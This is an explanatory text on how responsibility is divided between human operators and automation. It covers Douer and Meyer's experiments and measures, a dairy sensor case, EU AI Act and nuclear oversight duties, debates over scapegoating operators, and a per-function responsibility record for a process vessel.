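Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students, who inspected simulated factory items shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be longer, and a red or green light gave the automation's verdict. The researchers varied how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped to control how well the students could judge by eye. They compared the responsibility an ideal participant would take with the responsibility implied by the students' choices, and with the students' own ratings of their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

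| Student's ability | Automation's ability | Calculated | Measured | Student's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The gap between calculation and behaviour was largest for students with low ability and good automation. They trusted their own eyes too much and would have done better to follow the light every time. More human responsibility was a sign of worse performance here, so designers shouldn't aim for a high responsibility score.

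A second experiment, with 30 students, produced nearly the same gap (12% calculated, 43% measured). It also supported the prediction about preferences. When the automation flagged far more items than the students' payoffs justified, the calculated share rose to 73% and the measured share to 85%.

The students' ratings followed the same order as their measured shares. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge their own contribution quite accurately. However, they had to rescale the ratings to compare them with the measured shares, so the evidence supports the order better than the exact amounts.

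People seem to give automation less weight when they judge someone else's responsibility than when they judge their own. In Douer and Meyer's *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2020), 30 students did the inspection task while 30 others watched. With better automation, the students doing the task lowered their rating of their own responsibility from 4.5 to 2.5, while the observers lowered their rating of the students' responsibility only from 4.2 to 3.1. The observers' ratings were not significantly higher overall.

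#### The dairy with a false sensor

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy with a fault much like our vessel's. About once a month, a sensor on one of its 30 milk tanks falsely reports that the tank is empty. If the operator then starts the cleaning cycle, detergent ruins the milk.

The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Even when the operator remembers the tank as full, there is only about a 0.22% chance that it still holds milk. Complying in that case costs an average of about 11 shekels in ruined milk (0.0022 × 5,040), whereas going to look costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert is genuine. The best policy is always to comply, so the operator's calculated responsibility is zero.

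Douer and colleagues asked five people at the dairy about a case in which an operator complied and about 2,000 litres were lost. The control-room operator thought the responsibility was low. The shift supervisor, the finance and quality managers and a production worker put it at or near 100%. The researchers treat these answers as anecdotal because there were only five respondents.

The managers had a point, because the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier and a full tank usually lasts four hours. The calculated zero is based on the average alert, but an alert so soon after filling is much more suspicious, and a call to the supervisor might have saved the milk. On the other hand, the display could have shown when each tank was last filled. Omitting that was a design decision, and the calculation does not include the designer's share of responsibility.

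### When both act on the same wrong model

In our vessel, the false gauge is falling, so the controller and the operator both decide to shut the outlet. Anyone who knows the gauge reading can predict what the operator will do, so ResQu gives the operator a responsibility of zero. The remaining 100% shouldn't go to the automation, because reversing the formula to measure what the automation adds once we know everything about the operator also gives zero. The gauge determined both decisions, so neither party made a unique contribution. Douer and Meyer's calculations avoid this problem by assuming that the person and the automation observe uncorrelated things.

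Their 2023 paper proposes a different measure for a single past event. It compares three beliefs about the plant: S, which the person would hold using only the automation's information; H, which the person would hold using only their own; and C, which combines the two. The person's share is

D(C, S) ÷ [D(C, S) + D(C, H)],

where D, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs with nothing in common. The share is high when the combined belief is close to the person's own.

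According to Douer and Meyer, the person's share is 50% whenever S and H are equal, which would hold whether both were right or both wrong. But the 50% figure has no basis when there is a single shared gauge. Looking at the same reading twice adds no information, so all three beliefs are identical and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0.

The same paper has a more useful score for this case, which measures how reasonable the person's action was given what they knew:

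e^(expected value of the chosen action) ÷ e^(expected value of the best action).

In one example, an alarm sounds, but the person's own observation strongly suggests that it is false. Given both, there is only an 8% chance that the alarm is right. The person ignores the alarm, which turns out to be right, but the decision still scores 100%. Similarly, an operator who had only the false gauge might score well for shutting the outlet, but would score badly if they could also see the flow meters.

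However, the score depends on the units used to measure an action's value. If the chosen action is worth 1 unit less than the best one, it scores 37%. With units a tenth of the size, the same difference is 10 units and the score drops below 0.01%. Investigators can use the score to rank actions, but shouldn't read it as a percentage of blame.

#### The designer, the maintainer and the employer

None of these measures gives a separate share of responsibility to the designer who fitted only one gauge, the technician who didn't test it or the employer who left one operator to cope. Their decisions affect the probabilities, but the measures attribute those effects to the automation or the circumstances. For Texas City, the measures would not show how much the separate flow screens, the cancelled alarm checks and the operator's 29 consecutive shifts contributed.

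Douer and Meyer's 2018 paper describes another measure that could include these people. It gives each party a causal responsibility of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that party's action to make the difference. Suppose the operator and the controller would each have shut the outlet. The operator's choice would have mattered only if the controller had been switched off, so N is 1 and the operator's responsibility is 1/2. If a gauge test would have kept both from shutting it, the technician who skipped the test has an N of 0 and a responsibility of 1.

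These figures can add up to more than 1, because several people may each have been able to prevent the same accident. A court therefore couldn't use them directly to divide damages. Douer and Meyer rejected the measure for design work because it requires a known sequence of events, and a designer has to compare systems before anything has happened.

### Legal duties of oversight

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider of a high-risk AI system and the company that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If companies follow Article 26, it should prevent the simplest double bind, in which the overseer lacks authority.

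The Act's high-risk list covers safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system that protects a power grid could therefore qualify, while one that advises a refinery's operators might not. AI safety components in some regulated products, such as machinery, can also count as high-risk.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk duties and 2 August 2027 for those covering AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 at the latest for regulated products. Companies can check the current consolidated text for the dates in force.

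Nuclear law places duties on named individuals as well as on companies. In the United States, only licensed operators, or trainees under their direction, may handle a reactor's controls, and a licensed operator must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would provide it. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. This gives the people at the controls authority to match their duty. The NRC began a broad revision of its regulations in 2025, so the details may change.

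Licensing a reactor operator doesn't transfer the company's responsibility to that person. The IAEA's safety principles place the main responsibility for safety on the organisation that runs the plant. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability, that organisation generally has to compensate victims whether or not it was at fault. The conventions call it the "operator", which readers can easily take to mean the person in the control room.

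The AI Act requires oversight staff to be competent, but it doesn't license them individually or specify who pays for an accident. Neither the Act nor a reactor operator's licence guarantees that the person overseeing the automation has a measurement independent of it, so the designer still has to provide one.

### Whether operators become scapegoats

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016) that operators absorb blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish thinks that blaming the nearest operator can similarly protect the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed the operators.

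Some experimental evidence supports Elish's view. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants read about a crash and rated the responsibility of the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash.

But people don't always blame the human. *Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. The two results may be compatible. If a company tells an operator to supervise the automation at all times, any accident can look like a failure to supervise, so people may see the operator as the one who broke the norm.

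People who favor naming a responsible person reply that a function may be neglected if nobody has to answer for it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, describes how people who share a task with automation can feel less responsible for it, as they do when they share one with colleagues. Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that people initiate, supervise and manage automated systems, so there is less reason to fear that no human will be responsible.

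Naming someone as responsible is unlikely to have this effect unless that person also has a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen showed six actions, and an AI system made six, four, two or one of them available. Participants could also reject them all. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had less knowledge and less influence on the outcome. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

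Participants given only one action also made the most accurate decisions, because the AI had left only the correct one. A designer might therefore add a useless option so that operators feel responsible while the automation effectively decides. Faas and colleagues argue that oversight based on such pseudo-choices should not satisfy the EU AI Act. Their study measured feelings after a simulation with no real consequences, so it doesn't show whether feeling responsible makes operators more attentive over a long shift. Bainbridge's evidence on monitoring suggests that feeling responsible can't keep them attentive for long.

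The reply to Elish is convincing for functions that the named person can control. It is fair to hold an operator responsible for ignoring a clear conflict between the gauge and the flow meters, but not for a missing flow meter, which could be an engineering manager's responsibility. Naming several people, each for a specific function, keeps people accountable without putting all the responsibility on whoever was on shift.

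### The responsibility record

*Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (2026) argues that responsibility can't be given to an AI system, and that there is a need to predict where it should lie once the system is in use. A designer can do this with a record containing one row per function. The example below is for our vessel, and the test interval is illustrative.

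| Function | Who may act | On what information | Within what time | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the level in normal running | Level controller | Gauge A and the outlet valve's measured position | Continuously | Control engineer, for the tuning and limits |
| Respond to a slow rise | Operator | Gauge B, the flow meters and a colleague at the vessel | One hour, after which the automation makes a small cut in the inflow | Operator, for the decision; shift manager, for staffing |
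| Respond to a fast rise | Automation, by partly closing the inlet | Flow meters and an independent level switch | One minute | Process safety engineer, for the choice of action |
| Test the gauges | Instrument technician | Comparison with a sight glass | Every month | Technician, for the test; maintenance manager, for making time for it |
| Update the mass balance after a pipe is added | Control engineer | Current drawings and a test on the plant | Before restart | Engineering manager |

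The automation can be listed under "who may act", but never under "who answers". The people in the last column should agree to their entries before the plant starts, and confirm that they have the authority and budget to do what the entries require. Engineers should update the record whenever the equipment, software or staffing changes. They should also keep old versions, so that investigators can see what each person had agreed to when an accident happened.

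Sometimes a row reveals a double bind. For example, if the operator had to handle the fast rise alone, the vessel would overflow before they finished the diagnosis. Naming someone more senior in the last column wouldn't help, so the designer would have to change who acts or slow the rise.
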